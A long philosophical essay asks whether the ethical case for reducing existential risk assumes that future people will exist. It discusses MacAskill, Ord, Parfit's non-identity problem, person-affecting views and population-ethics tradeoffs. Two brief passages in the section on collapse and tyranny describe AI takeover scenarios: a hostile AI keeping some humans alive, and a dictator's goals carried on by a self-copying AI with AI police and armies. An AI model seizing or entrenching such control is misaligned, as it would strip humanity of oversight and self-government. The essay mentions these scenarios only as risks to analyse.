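# Does the ethical case for reducing existential risk assume that future people will exist?

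## The argument and the distinctions it needs

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. Human extinction is the clearest example. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be another, even though people would go on living under it. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) instead reserves the term for near-future events that would drastically reduce the number of people still to come, so an everlasting tyranny with a large population would not count.

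The ethical case for preventing such events rests largely on how much future human life they would prevent. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made that case to a general audience in *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), an essay for the New York Times. He calculates that if humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, 99.5 percent of all human life still lies ahead, even if world population falls to a tenth of its present size. He uses "longtermism" to mean the idea that influencing this long future for the better is a key moral priority of our time.

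Critics object that an argument based on the interests of people in the year 3000 seems to assume that those people will exist, which is uncertain if humanity may die out.

### What defenders say about future people

MacAskill introduces future people with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards on the path, where a child may later cut herself. The harm matters just as much whether it happens in a week, a decade or a century. He then writes, in a line critics have seized on, "Future people, after all, are people. They will exist." But later in the same essay he warns that civilization may end and leave us no future at all, depending in significant part on what we do today. He cites his colleague Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and anyone who takes that estimate seriously cannot think our descendants are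 guaranteed to exist.

Ord's statements divide in the same way. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, quotes two passages from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In one, about people who will exist, Ord writes that people matter equally whenever they live, and that a distance of a thousand years doesn't reduce the value of their happiness or the horror of their suffering. The other is about people who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe. Ord imagines our generation as the last, and the millions of generations who would then never live. The catastrophe would not kill them, he writes, but "it would foreclose their very existence."

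Noah Scales takes up this point in an online discussion, *Will longtermists self-efface* (2022). Longtermists want to protect humanity against extinction, and he argues that they would see no need to if they truly believed that the future would contain a great many people. They must therefore believe only that future people could exist. In his view, a person who we believe will exist has moral status now, just as someone alive today does, but a person who exists in only one of several possible futures has none. For example, he denies that he owes anything to a child he could still father but does not plan to have.

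The philosopher Michael Plant made a related complaint in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), a review of MacAskill's book. He argues that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, and we can benefit or harm them, whereas the people of the far future are "hypothetical", since none of them will exist if humanity dies out. Plant asks whether we can harm James Bond, though he concedes that Bond is fictional and not merely hypothetical. He thinks MacAskill needed the premise that hypothetical people count, and that readers might have been sceptical of it.

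The sentence "They will exist" was meant to answer the view that people who do not yet exist can have no claims on us. Lawrence E. Johnson, an earlier writer on obligations to posterity, used nearly the same words in reply to that view. He said that future generations do not exist now but are going to, and that it is unfair to muck things up for them before they arrive. This reply works well enough against that view, but it becomes problematic when a defender applies it to extinction.

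Bramble illustrates the problem by imagining that astronomers discover an asteroid that will obliterate the Earth in 200 years unless we act. Longtermists would want to spend money urgently on stopping it, rather than conclude that nobody need spend money on the distant future because there will now be no distant generations. Bramble infers that their fundamental aim is to make it more likely that there will be future people at all, provided those people are happy. The inference is a little hasty, because the asteroid would also kill everyone alive in 200 years, and Bramble himself goes on to give their welfare as a reason to stop it. We can fairly say that the people it would kill will exist, but we can say the same of the generations after them only if we assume that somebody stops the asteroid.

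### The reply in two parts

A defender can grant that the existence of future people is uncertain and argue that we owe the future care on either supposition:

1. If future people will exist, we are responsible for how our acts affect them.
2. If future people might not exist, recklessly preventing their existence is itself a serious wrong.
3. Either future people will exist or they might not.
4. So, either way, we have strong moral reason to take care over acts that could ruin humanity's future or end it.

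Step 3 is a truism if "will exist" means "are certain to exist". In ordinary speech its two halves overlap, since people may come to exist even though nothing today guarantees it. This overlap does little to weaken the argument, because someone who does not know which supposition is true has to consider both premises. But the premises support different kinds of care, since premise 1 is about how people's lives go and premise 2 is about whether there are any people at all. A person who accepts only premise 1 has a reason not to poison the rivers and to protect whoever would die in a catastrophe, but no reason yet to want anyone to exist afterwards.

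Premise 1 depends on three conditions. First, a harm must be as bad in the distant future as it would be today. Plant and Bramble both accept this, despite their doubts about longtermism. Second, our acts must be able to affect future people for the worse. The non-identity problem complicates this condition, because a policy big enough to matter will usually also change who comes into existence. Third, there must be future people to harm. Premise 1 therefore applies to a permanent tyranny, which would have subjects, but it has no implications for the centuries after an extinction, when nobody would exist.

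The argument depends more on premise 2. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of serious harm, whether or not the harm follows. A driver who races past a school at closing time is reckless even if every child gets home. A charge of recklessness therefore presupposes that the outcome being risked would be a serious harm. Here the outcome is that certain people never live, and several philosophers deny that this harms anyone. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have joined T. M. Scanlon in arguing that people cannot have an interest in being brought into existence, and that extinction must therefore be wrong for some other reason.

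Extinction might wrong the people whom the catastrophe kills. It might also wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong our forebears by making their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Either wrong could make it wrong to risk extinction, but not for the sake of the people who never come to exist, which is how most readers will understand premise 2. Anyone who defends the premise in that sense must also explain why a couple who decide against having a child do no wrong, although they too prevent somebody's existence.

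Recklessness also requires someone to take the risk. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* distinguishes risks that would disappear if we changed our behaviour, such as those from climate change, from risks for which we bear no responsibility, like the event behind the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Premise 2 easily applies to the first kind. Whether it also applies to a government that knows about an asteroid and neglects to deflect it depends on whether failing to remove a danger can be reckless.

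### Three situations behind "might not exist"

The phrase "might not exist" covers situations that need different treatment, and some notation helps distinguish them. Suppose we can choose between two options, A and B. Let *q*(A) be the probability that people are alive at a given date, say 2300, if we choose A, and *q*(B) the probability if we choose B.

Existence is certain when *q*(A) and *q*(B) both equal 1. No one's existence in 2300 is certain in this strict sense, but cases nearer in time come close. One person who answered Scales described a hospital that holds back some supplies because it knows new patients will arrive next month. The patients will come whether or not the hospital prepares for them, and the only open question is how well it will treat them.

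Existence is uncertain but unaffected by our choice when *q*(A) and *q*(B) are equal and less than 1. Suppose a town is deciding whether to line a pit of toxic waste that will otherwise leak in 2300. There is a 10 percent chance that an unforeseeable and unstoppable burst of radiation from space sterilises the Earth before then, so *q* is 0.9 whether or not the town lines the pit. The town's reason to line it is conditional: if there are people, the leak will make them ill.

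Existence depends on our choice when *q*(A) and *q*(B) differ. This is the case when a couple decides whether to have a child and, on a far larger scale, when a government decides whether to deflect Bramble's asteroid.

Choosing A over B reduces the risk of extinction exactly when *q*(A) is larger than *q*(B). If a programme raises the probability of survival from 0.90 to 0.95, its whole contribution to preventing extinction is that difference of 0.05. If people are strictly guaranteed to exist, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so there is no extinction to prevent. Scales is right about this, and the point extends further than he took it, because the difference is also zero in the second situation, where survival is uncertain but we cannot affect it. We can reduce extinction risk only in the third situation.

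Scales was asking about people whose existence depends on us, and much of the online exchange with him missed this. The person answering him pointed out that "probably" does not mean "inevitably", and gave the example of a driver who should buy insurance because he will probably have an accident within ten years. That answers any demand for certainty, but not Scales's harder point, because the driver exists whether or not he buys the policy. Another example, a bomb buried in a park with a timer set for 200 years, has the same problem, since it harms people who will exist anyway.

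Scales conceded that one can consistently work against extinction while believing that humanity will survive, so long as one believes that the work will get done and will cause the survival. Similarly, a student can be confident of passing an exam because she intends to study for it. The forecast that future people will exist then assumes our own efforts, so we cannot use it to decide whether to make them. If the student decides that she need not study because she will pass, she loses her reason for expecting to pass. While the choice is still open, the people whose existence depends on it belong in the third situation, however optimistic we are about what we will choose. Scales also said that he might act on behalf of people who could exist, just in case and to avoid regret, without granting them moral status. This narrows the practical gap between him and his opponents, but it would not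 support the claim that causing extinction wrongs those people.

A defender can make the claims the argument needs about future people without assuming that they will exist. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks how good the future would be on the assumption that humanity survives to some chosen date. Survival beyond that date is still a matter of probability. The defender can safely assert that if humanity survives to 2300, there will be people then with joys and pains. This conditional claim is enough for premise 1. For premise 2, it describes what extinction would prevent, but leaves open whether preventing it is a loss, and to whom.

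### Some people, and this particular person

It can be certain that some people will exist even though no particular person is certain to exist, just as a raffle is certain to have a winner although no ticket is certain to win.

The gap is wider for the unborn, because both their identity and their circumstances are unsettled. The Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014) gives the example of Linda, who would have lived a happy life if Lucia's ovum and Leo's sperm had joined. Lucia and Leo never meet, so Linda never exists and is a merely possible person. Other children may well grow up in the same town, so nobody could notice her absence from the population.

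Plant draws on both ideas. He says far-future people are hypothetical because humanity may go extinct, and adds that our policies change who exists later, so that Angela never lives and Bob does. These are separate kinds of dependence, since only the second would remain if survival to 2300 were assured. There would certainly be billions of people then, but almost none of them would have existed whatever we did today. Scales has the looser sense in mind when he grants moral status to those who will exist. He includes the people who will be born over the next 60 or 70 years, although he does not know who they will be.

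### Whom the main views count

How much these distinctions matter depends on whether and when the well-being of someone who might never live affects what we should do. Philosophers study this question in population ethics.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, express this total as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both total 1,000, so they are equally good. A life above zero on this scale is worth living. The total view counts extra well-being equally whether it goes to people who already exist or comes from adding new people. Adding a happy child therefore raises the total, while adding a miserable one lowers it.

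On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so that adding happy people is not in itself an improvement. The idea draws support from a second claim, that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since the one who never exists is not there to be worse off. (Usage varies, and some authors define these views by their upshot: Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, takes them to permit us to create people with good lives, other things being equal, but never to require it.)

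Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives an example that shows how far the two approaches differ. You have $4,500 to give away. One charity will save a child from malaria, who then lives another 70 good years. The other works on nuclear risk, and your gift would raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>−16</sup>). If humanity does survive, you expect a hundred quadrillion (10<sup>17</sup>) good lives of 70 years each, so the gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. On the total view, the second gift is better because 700 years is more than 70. On a person-affecting view, the years can't be compared this way, because the child exists whichever charity you choose, while nearly all of the 700 years belong to people who might never exist.

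Greaves's *Population axiology* distinguishes three versions of the person-affecting view, which differ over who matters. Under presentism, only people alive when we make the choice matter. Under necessitarianism, only people who will exist whatever we choose matter, so the same person can matter in one decision and not in another. Under actualism, everyone who ever actually lives matters, whether past, present or future, but people who merely could have lived do not.

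The procreation asymmetry, which does not line up with these distinctions, is the claim that there is reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. A theorist who accepts it gives full weight to an added person's possible suffering but none to her possible flourishing.

| View | People alive now | Future people who exist on every option | People who exist on only some options |
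|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Count | Count | Count |
| Presentism | Count | Do not count | Do not count |
| Necessitarianism | Count | Count | Do not count |
| Actualism | Count | Count | Count only if they do in fact come to exist |
| Person-affecting view with the procreation asymmetry | Count | Count | Count only if their lives would be miserable |

The third column includes fewer people than it seems to. A person belongs there only if she would exist whichever option is chosen, and someone else existing in her place does not count. For choices with large effects, the column includes many people who will be born soon but almost nobody who will be born centuries from now. A necessitarian may therefore have little to say about the year 2300, even if humanity is certain to survive until then.

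Scales's own position is closest to actualism. W. V. Quine held a view of this kind. As Gustafsson (2024) describes it in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, the interests of future people matter, but those of possible people who never become actual do not. The view has the odd result that who counts can depend on what we do. If we prevent extinction, the generations that follow are actual and their interests mattered all along, whereas if we let it happen, those people never become actual and their interests never counted.

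## Broken glass, depleted resources and a collapse with survivors

The first part of the reply is that if future people will exist, we are responsible for how our acts affect them. This is easiest to accept when one careless person injures one child. It is harder to accept for a national policy, because the policy changes who is born. The principle does not apply to an act that ends humanity, because there would be no future people for the act to affect.

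### Broken glass and a new curriculum

MacAskill's story of the hiker and the glass bottle goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. His act harms her in the ordinary sense, although she did not exist when he acted. In *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022), a profile by the Boston broadcaster GBH, the gap is millions of years, and MacAskill still counts the injury as harm.

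tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, turned the story against people who say that only those alive now matter. One of them was a student who cared about "kids going hungry today, not hypothetical future people." In tlevin's version, the hiker leaves the broken bottle where it fell and comes back ten years later in time to see a child cut herself on it. He feels guilty until he thinks to ask how old she is. She is eight, so she did not exist when he dropped the glass, and he concludes that he did nothing wrong. He then drops a second bottle and leaves that one too. If the child had been eleven, his own theory would have condemned him.

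In a companion case, an education official spends a year writing a better kindergarten curriculum, which schools begin teaching to five-year-olds six years later. A friend who thinks that only existing people have interests advises the official to work on the second-grade curriculum instead, because the children who will use it are already alive. Hardly anyone would accept this advice.

Both cases count against presentism, because the presentist has to care about the date of birth of the person who gets hurt or helped. They do not count against necessitarianism. The eight-year-old would have existed whether or not the hiker picked up the glass, so a necessitarian counts her injury in full, and can say the same of nearly all the kindergarteners. Plant complained in the comments that the cases were uncharitable, since they did not address the best version of the person-affecting view. tlevin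 conceded that other versions may escape them, and replied that the post was meant for the view that people actually express in conversation. (Thornley's arguments reach person-affecting views more widely.)

The hundred-year gap does pose a problem for necessitarians. Greaves and MacAskill note in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that even trivial acts tend to change who exists in the far future. Stooping to pick up glass makes the hiker a minute late, which makes someone else late, and a century later the child in the wood may be a different child. Parfit thinks we can ignore effects on identity that we can't predict, and treat such choices as if they affected the same people either way. Without some permission of this kind, necessitarians can't count the harm even to the child in the wood.

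### A 30 percent chance of a child

Neither Parfit's case nor tlevin's requires the hiker to know that a child will come. Suppose he drops the bottle beside a remote trail that may fall out of use. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, and if it does, there is a one in three chance that a child ever walks there. The chance that the glass cuts anyone is then 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 percent. If a cut counts as 100 units of harm and the nuisance of picking up the glass as 2, leaving it does an expected harm of 30, fifteen times the nuisance of picking it up.

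In general, the hiker should pick up the glass if *pH* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a child comes, *H* is the harm to her and *c* is the burden on him. With these numbers, he should pick it up unless *p* is below 2 percent. A guarantee that a child will come would strengthen his reason, but he already has a good one without it. The possibility that humanity dies out lowers *p* in the same way as the possibility that the trail closes.

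We already judge carelessness towards living people in this way. Parfit imagines shooting an arrow into a distant wood, where it wounds someone. If he should have known there might be a person in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence, and not knowing who it was is no excuse. One commenter on tlevin's post imagined a well with between one and five people trapped at the bottom. It is hard to see why the rescuers should discount the people who might not be there by more than the probability that they aren't.

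Scales, who counts only people he believes will exist, disagrees. He told tlevin that "belief in a future is a binary thing to me", and said he gives no weight to ghosts or travellers from parallel universes, though he can't rule them out. tlevin thought it odd to count everyone with a 50.01 percent chance of existing and nobody with a 49.99 percent chance.

The broken glass example shows the problem with Scales's rule. If a hundred hikers, each on a separate trail like this one, followed the rule, each would correctly think that a child probably won't come and would leave the glass, and about thirty children would get hurt. The ghost example doesn't justify the rule, because someone who weighs outcomes by probability can give ghosts so little weight that they never affect a decision. Scales may have a point about vast populations at tiny probabilities, where multiplying produces conclusions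 that many people distrust, but a 30 percent chance is far from tiny.

### Lives saved by a sea wall, and the lives that follow

The largest of tlevin's cases concerns an architect who turns down a better-paid job to design sea walls for Bangladesh. The government takes twenty years to build them. When a typhoon strikes in 2042, the walls save thousands of lives. The architect's share of the credit is perhaps 1 percent, or dozens of lives. By donating part of the larger salary, the architect might have saved dozens of people from malaria instead. A presentist comparing the two careers would need to know how many of the people saved by the walls were over twenty, because anyone younger did not exist when the architect chose between the jobs.

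Robi Rahman used an example to ask Scales which future people he counts. Suppose a donor can either give bed nets to elderly people in malarial areas, for a benefit *X*, or pay for a sea wall that will save people who are not yet born but will be, for a benefit *Y*. The people saved by the wall will have children who would not otherwise have lived, for a further benefit *Z*. Rahman asked whether the right comparison was *X* against *Y*, leaving out *Z*, and Scales said yes.

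Suppose the nets would save 1,000 people and the wall would save 800, who would go on to have 500 children, and that every life counts equally. A presentist counts 1,000 lives for the nets and none for the wall, and buys the nets. Scales counts 800 for the wall, so he also buys the nets, though he would switch if the wall saved 1,001. On the total view, the children count too, so the wall is worth 1,300 lives and is the better choice.

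Scales added that if other people have already decided to build the wall, and he is sure the survivors will have children, then those children have moral status for him even before they are conceived. This fits what necessitarians believe, though it sounds arbitrary. A minister deciding whether to build the wall does not count the 500, but an official planning schools behind a wall that is going up regardless must count them, because they will exist whatever the official does.

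The distinction between *Y* and *Z* also applies to extinction. If the typhoon were going to kill everyone on Earth, *Y* would be the people alive that day, and the first part of the reply would apply to them. *Z* would be every later generation, whose lives hold most of the value at stake according to defenders of existential risk reduction. tlevin accepted that whether future people matter is a separate question from whether it is better to have more of them, and that the cases answer only the first.

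### Depletion and the non-identity problem

The glass and, near enough, the sea wall leave the same people in existence whichever way we choose. Large policies do not. In Parfit's best-known example, a community must choose whether to deplete certain resources or conserve them. If it chooses Depletion, people will live slightly better for two centuries. After that, for many centuries, they will live much worse than people would have lived under Conservation, though their lives will still be worth living. Most of us think that Depletion wrongs the people who come later, or at least harms them. Parfit argues that it does not:

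1. If your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did, you would never have existed.
2. A policy that affects the standard of living also affects whom people marry and when they conceive.
3. These effects spread, and after one or two centuries the community contains nobody who would have been born under the other policy.
4. So the people who live in the poor centuries after Depletion would never have existed under Conservation.
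5. Their lives are worth living, and having such a life is not worse for a person than never existing.
6. So Depletion is worse for nobody who ever lives.

Familiar examples make it plausible that policies change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

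If an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone, the argument implies that centuries of needless poverty give us no reason to conserve. This is the non-identity problem. Because of it, necessitarianism implies that the careless hiker acted wrongly but provides no objection to Depletion on behalf of anyone living in 2400.

Parfit thinks this conclusion so implausible that we should give up the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. He proposes instead that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Suppose that five billion people will be alive in 2400 on either policy, with an average well-being of 40 under Depletion and 70 under Conservation. On this principle Depletion is worse, even though none of the five billion people who live under Depletion could have had 70. The principle doesn't cover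 cases where the numbers differ. Parfit hoped for a wider theory, which he called Theory X, that would cover them, but he did not claim to have found it.

Parfit uses two medical programmes to test whether it matters that the victims would not otherwise have existed. A government can afford only one of them. The first tests pregnant women for a treatable condition that would otherwise disable the child. The second tests women before they conceive, for a condition that would have the same effect on the child but goes away if they wait two months. Under each programme, 1,000 fewer disabled children would be born every year. If the government cancels the first, particular children will have a disability that doctors could have prevented. If it cancels the second, the children born disabled would never have existed had the programme gone ahead. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile,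 and reports that more people agree with him than disagree. He argues that the children in one group would be no worse off than those in the other, so neither group has the stronger claim to help.

Other philosophers have tried to keep the idea that somebody is harmed. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating* (2004) that non-identity cases do involve harm, and that this harm explains why the acts are wrong. Parfit moved some way back towards the person-affecting side in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), which defends "wide" principles that recognise benefits to people in being brought into existence. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, uses "wide" for any view that usually requires us to improve future lives even when doing so changes whose lives they are. A narrow view considers only whether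 some particular person could have been better off, so unlike a wide view it does not condemn Depletion.

Anyone who wants the first part of the reply to apply over centuries must therefore accept a further principle. Accepting it seems worthwhile to me, as it did to Parfit, but it changes what the reply means. "We are responsible for how our acts affect them" suggests a duty to each person affected, while Parfit's principle is about how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

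### Kumar on putting future people at risk

Rahul Kumar, a philosopher who follows Scanlon, tries to show that the duty is owed to future people themselves. He uses Parfit's Risky Policy example, in which a community buries nuclear waste in ground that will be free of earthquakes for the next few centuries, and lives somewhat better as a result. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and people born after the leak get an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. None of them would have existed under the safer policy, and their lives are worth living. Kumar still thinks the policy wrongs them.

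He starts with a driver who speeds past a parent and a child learning to ride a bicycle. The driver wrongs them both by exposing them to unjustified danger, even if no one is hurt. So someone can wrong a person without leaving them worse off.

Kumar then argues that when we say someone has a certain risk of dying on the motorway, we describe her as a member of a class, such as people who drive on it, and don't need to know who she is. He imagines prospective parents whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to prevent birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Given what they knew, they still put their child at risk, although they couldn't have known which child it would be.

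The last step comes from Scanlon's theory, on which an act wrongs someone if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by asking what reasons people in a given position generally have to object to it. Anyone living in the far future has a strong reason not to want a disease that kills at 40, while we want the Risky Policy only for a slightly better standard of living. People in the far future could therefore reasonably reject a principle that allowed the policy, so adopting the policy wrongs whoever lives then.

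One objection is that these people will be glad of the policy, since they owe their lives to it. Parfit makes a similar point with a man, born to a 14-year-old mother, who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man was glad to be alive, and if someone had told him that his birth violated his right to a good start in life, he could have waived the right. Kumar replies that a choice is not permissible just because people cannot regret it. They can still blame us for how little we cared about whoever would be living there.

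A harder objection concerns how Kumar describes the victims. The people who choose the policy know that anyone it kills will owe her existence to it. Parfit contrasts these people with a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and so escapes conscription into a war that would have killed him. The driver is to blame because he had no idea that the crash would save a life, whereas the community knows that its choice will be worse for nobody. The victims have a complaint if we describe them as "people who will live in the far future", but it is much less clear that they do if we describe them as "people who will live only if we choose this policy". Kumar prefers general descriptions partly because we can't be expected to know the details of other people's lives when we decide how to act, but this fact is easy to know. His account therefore explains the common reaction to the Risky Policy well,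 but it doesn't quite show that everyone must share it.

Kumar's account does fit the uncertainty about human survival. Kumar judges a risk by what the choosers could know beforehand, so they need only good reason to think that there will be people near the waste, not a guarantee. On this account, though, somebody must eventually fill the position. If humanity dies out before the earthquake, the community was reckless but, by luck, wronged no one.

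### A world with no people

The remaining duty is conditional. If there are people in the future, we must not harm them or leave them worse off than people in their place could have been. We would also fulfil this duty if no one existed in the future, just as someone who promises to feed any dog they own keeps that promise if they never own one.

The hiker's calculation has the same feature. The expected harm is *pH*, and he can reduce it to zero by picking up the glass, which removes *H*, or by making sure no child ever walks there, which removes *p*. Either option fulfills this duty equally well. A reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers' *What do we owe to people who don't yet exist* saw what this implies about having children. If it is wrong to harm future people but not wrong to prevent their existence, it seems better to have no children than to bring them into a world we have damaged even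 slightly. But if it *is* wrong to prevent their existence, we seem to have a tremendous obligation to reproduce.

Thomas makes the worry more precise with an example. Adam, who represents the present generation, has a well-being of 10. We can add nobody, or we can add three people without making him worse off: Eve and Cain, whose lives are also pretty good, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad, at −1. Abel has a complaint if we add them, but nobody has one if we don't. Someone who cares only about complaints should therefore add nobody, and since any long future will contain some bad lives, the same reasoning favours extinction.

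Thomas doesn't find this compelling, and borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain may not require us to create them, but they can justify going ahead despite Abel. A case from Parfit suggests the same. A fourteen-year-old girl knows that an illness will make her sterile within a year. Any child she has now will begin life badly, though his life will be worth living, and she can avoid this bad beginning only by remaining childless. Her choice to have a child seems unobjectionable, unlike that of a girl who could have waited.

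So a conditional duty need not imply that humanity should go extinct. But these replies show at most that humanity may continue. Someone who thinks we *ought* to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations needs a different kind of reason, which examples like the broken glass cannot provide.

### Collapse and tyranny

Some existential catastrophes leave people alive, and the duty not to harm clearly applies in these cases. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. To illustrate collapse, he asked readers of the Los Angeles Review of Books to imagine a disaster that destroys civilisation and also ruins the environment. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, adds the possibility that a hostile artificial intelligence takes over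 but keeps some humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas.

A tyranny has to last to count as an existential catastrophe, and the tyrant's death could end it. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a dictatorship might outlast its dictator. If it were the first to build superintelligent AI, and had enough of a lead, it could dominate the world. An AI police force would put down rebellions, and an AI army would not stage a coup. Before he died, the dictator could hand control to an AI that shared his goals, which could copy itself and need never die. Greaves and MacAskill call such an arrangement a persistent state, meaning one that will probably last for an extremely long time once the world is in it.

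Greaves and MacAskill accept that on a person-affecting view extinction is in itself "at worst neutral". A lasting tyranny is different because there will be a large population either way, and our choice affects how well people live. The non-identity problem applies here too, because the subjects of the tyranny and the citizens of a free world would soon be different people. On a narrow view, the tyranny is worse only if life under it is not worth living. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as a reason to reject narrow views, and they think wide views will tend to agree with the total view about such cases.

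Ord concludes that disputes in population ethics matter less than one might expect. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Michael Aird quotes, he grants that under some theories, concern for future generations gives us no reason to avoid extinction, but he says that under all except the most implausible theories, avoiding an irrevocable collapse is immensely important. Because most of the dangers that could wipe us out could also cause a collapse, he sees "not much practical difference" between the theories.

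Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, shares Ord's priorities and leans towards the total view, but thinks this argument goes too far. His main objection is that people can agree that something is bad but disagree enormously about how bad it is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that without a catastrophe ten billion people would live in each century, with an average well-being of 80. The table gives the loss per century, excluding the people killed by the catastrophe. The wide view used here compares an equal number of lives from each future, as many as the smaller one contains, and ignores the additional happy people in the larger one.

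| Catastrophe | People per century | Average well-being | Loss on the total view | Loss on the wide view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting tyranny | 10 billion | 20 | 600 billion | 600 billion |
| Permanent collapse | 100 million | 20 | 798 billion | 6 billion |
| Extinction | None | None | 800 billion | 0 |

Collapse is almost as bad as extinction on the total view, while on the wide view it is bad but the loss is 133 times smaller, because only 100 million people are there to suffer it. Aird points out that the enormous stakes persuade people to work on existential risk despite doubts about whether they can achieve anything. If the stakes are small enough, more predictable work, such as improving the lives of animals now, may be the better choice.

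Aird's second objection is that life after a collapse might still be worth living. If so, people who accept the procreation asymmetry may not mind a collapse that lowers the average from 80 to 20. This holds for narrow versions of the asymmetry, but Thomas has constructed a wide version that would still count the fall. Thomas also thinks that a great many views with the asymmetry will require sacrifices from us to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

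The third objection is factual. Aird suspects that a collapsed civilisation would either recover or die out within some thousands of years. On the wide view, the figures above give a loss of 60 trillion for a collapse that lasts a million years, but 300 billion for one that lasts five thousand. If the survivors then die out, the wide view adds no further loss for the generations that would have followed.

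Aird seems to be right about collapse. Ord's claim is more plausible for tyranny, where the two views agree on the size of the loss, but his other premise is then harder to defend. An asteroid or a pandemic that could kill everyone could plausibly cause a collapse instead, but it is much less obvious that either would lead to an everlasting dictatorship. A person who accepts only the first part of the reply would still want to prevent some existential catastrophes. She would probably spend less than Ord would on tracking asteroids and more on keeping any one government from dominating the world.

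### Improving the future before securing it

Some people go further and argue that improving futures with people in them should come before preventing extinction. On a person-affecting view, the argument is that extinction this century would be terrible for the roughly eight billion people it killed, but if humanity survives, its descendants could be vastly more numerous. How well their lives go will matter even if adding happy people has no value, so we should put most of our effort into making sure those lives go well, if they happen. This argument assumes either a wide view or a future bad enough to contain miserable lives, for the reasons given in the discussion of Depletion.

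In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes a case for this kind of work without relying on a person-affecting view. He supposes humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if we do, the future will be only 10 percent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible if we survive would gain 80 percent of the missing 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of that future from 10 to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing the risk altogether.

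The ratio depends heavily on the estimates. If we had a 50 percent chance of surviving, and expected a surviving future to be 60 percent as good as the best one, removing the risk would gain 30 percent of the best future's value and perfecting the future would gain only 20 percent. Both figures assume complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that we may not know how to improve the long-run future, and he claims only that such work is comparable in priority to preventing catastrophe. During an online debate on the question in March 2025, one contributor to the *Discussion Thread* (2025) thought that the value of a surviving civilisation was probably positive, but not robustly so, and that improving the future was the safer choice if anyone could do it.

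The two aims can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a time when small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 percent. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do, and mark the values without the world government with a 0 and those with it with a 1. The change in expected value is then

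(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>).

If we set *K*<sub>0</sub> at 1, this comes to 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05), or −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good even on the total view. Someone who accepts only the duty not to harm future people would count the loss of 0.05 in much the same way, at least on a wide view. But she would replace the gain of 0.01 with the far smaller value of a 1 percent chance of saving the people who would be alive when the terrorists struck.

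## A nuclear war that kills 99 or 100 percent of people

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater than the difference between the two wars, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) later found that most people do. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

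A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the eight billion people alive today would kill 7.92 billion, and one that kills everyone would kill another 80 million. If only people alive now count, the first 7.92 billion deaths are 99 times as bad as the last 80 million. But the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years. If those people count too, and the survivors of the 99 percent war would have rebuilt, killing the survivors also prevents 500 trillion future lives, about 63,000 times the number lost in the 99 percent war.

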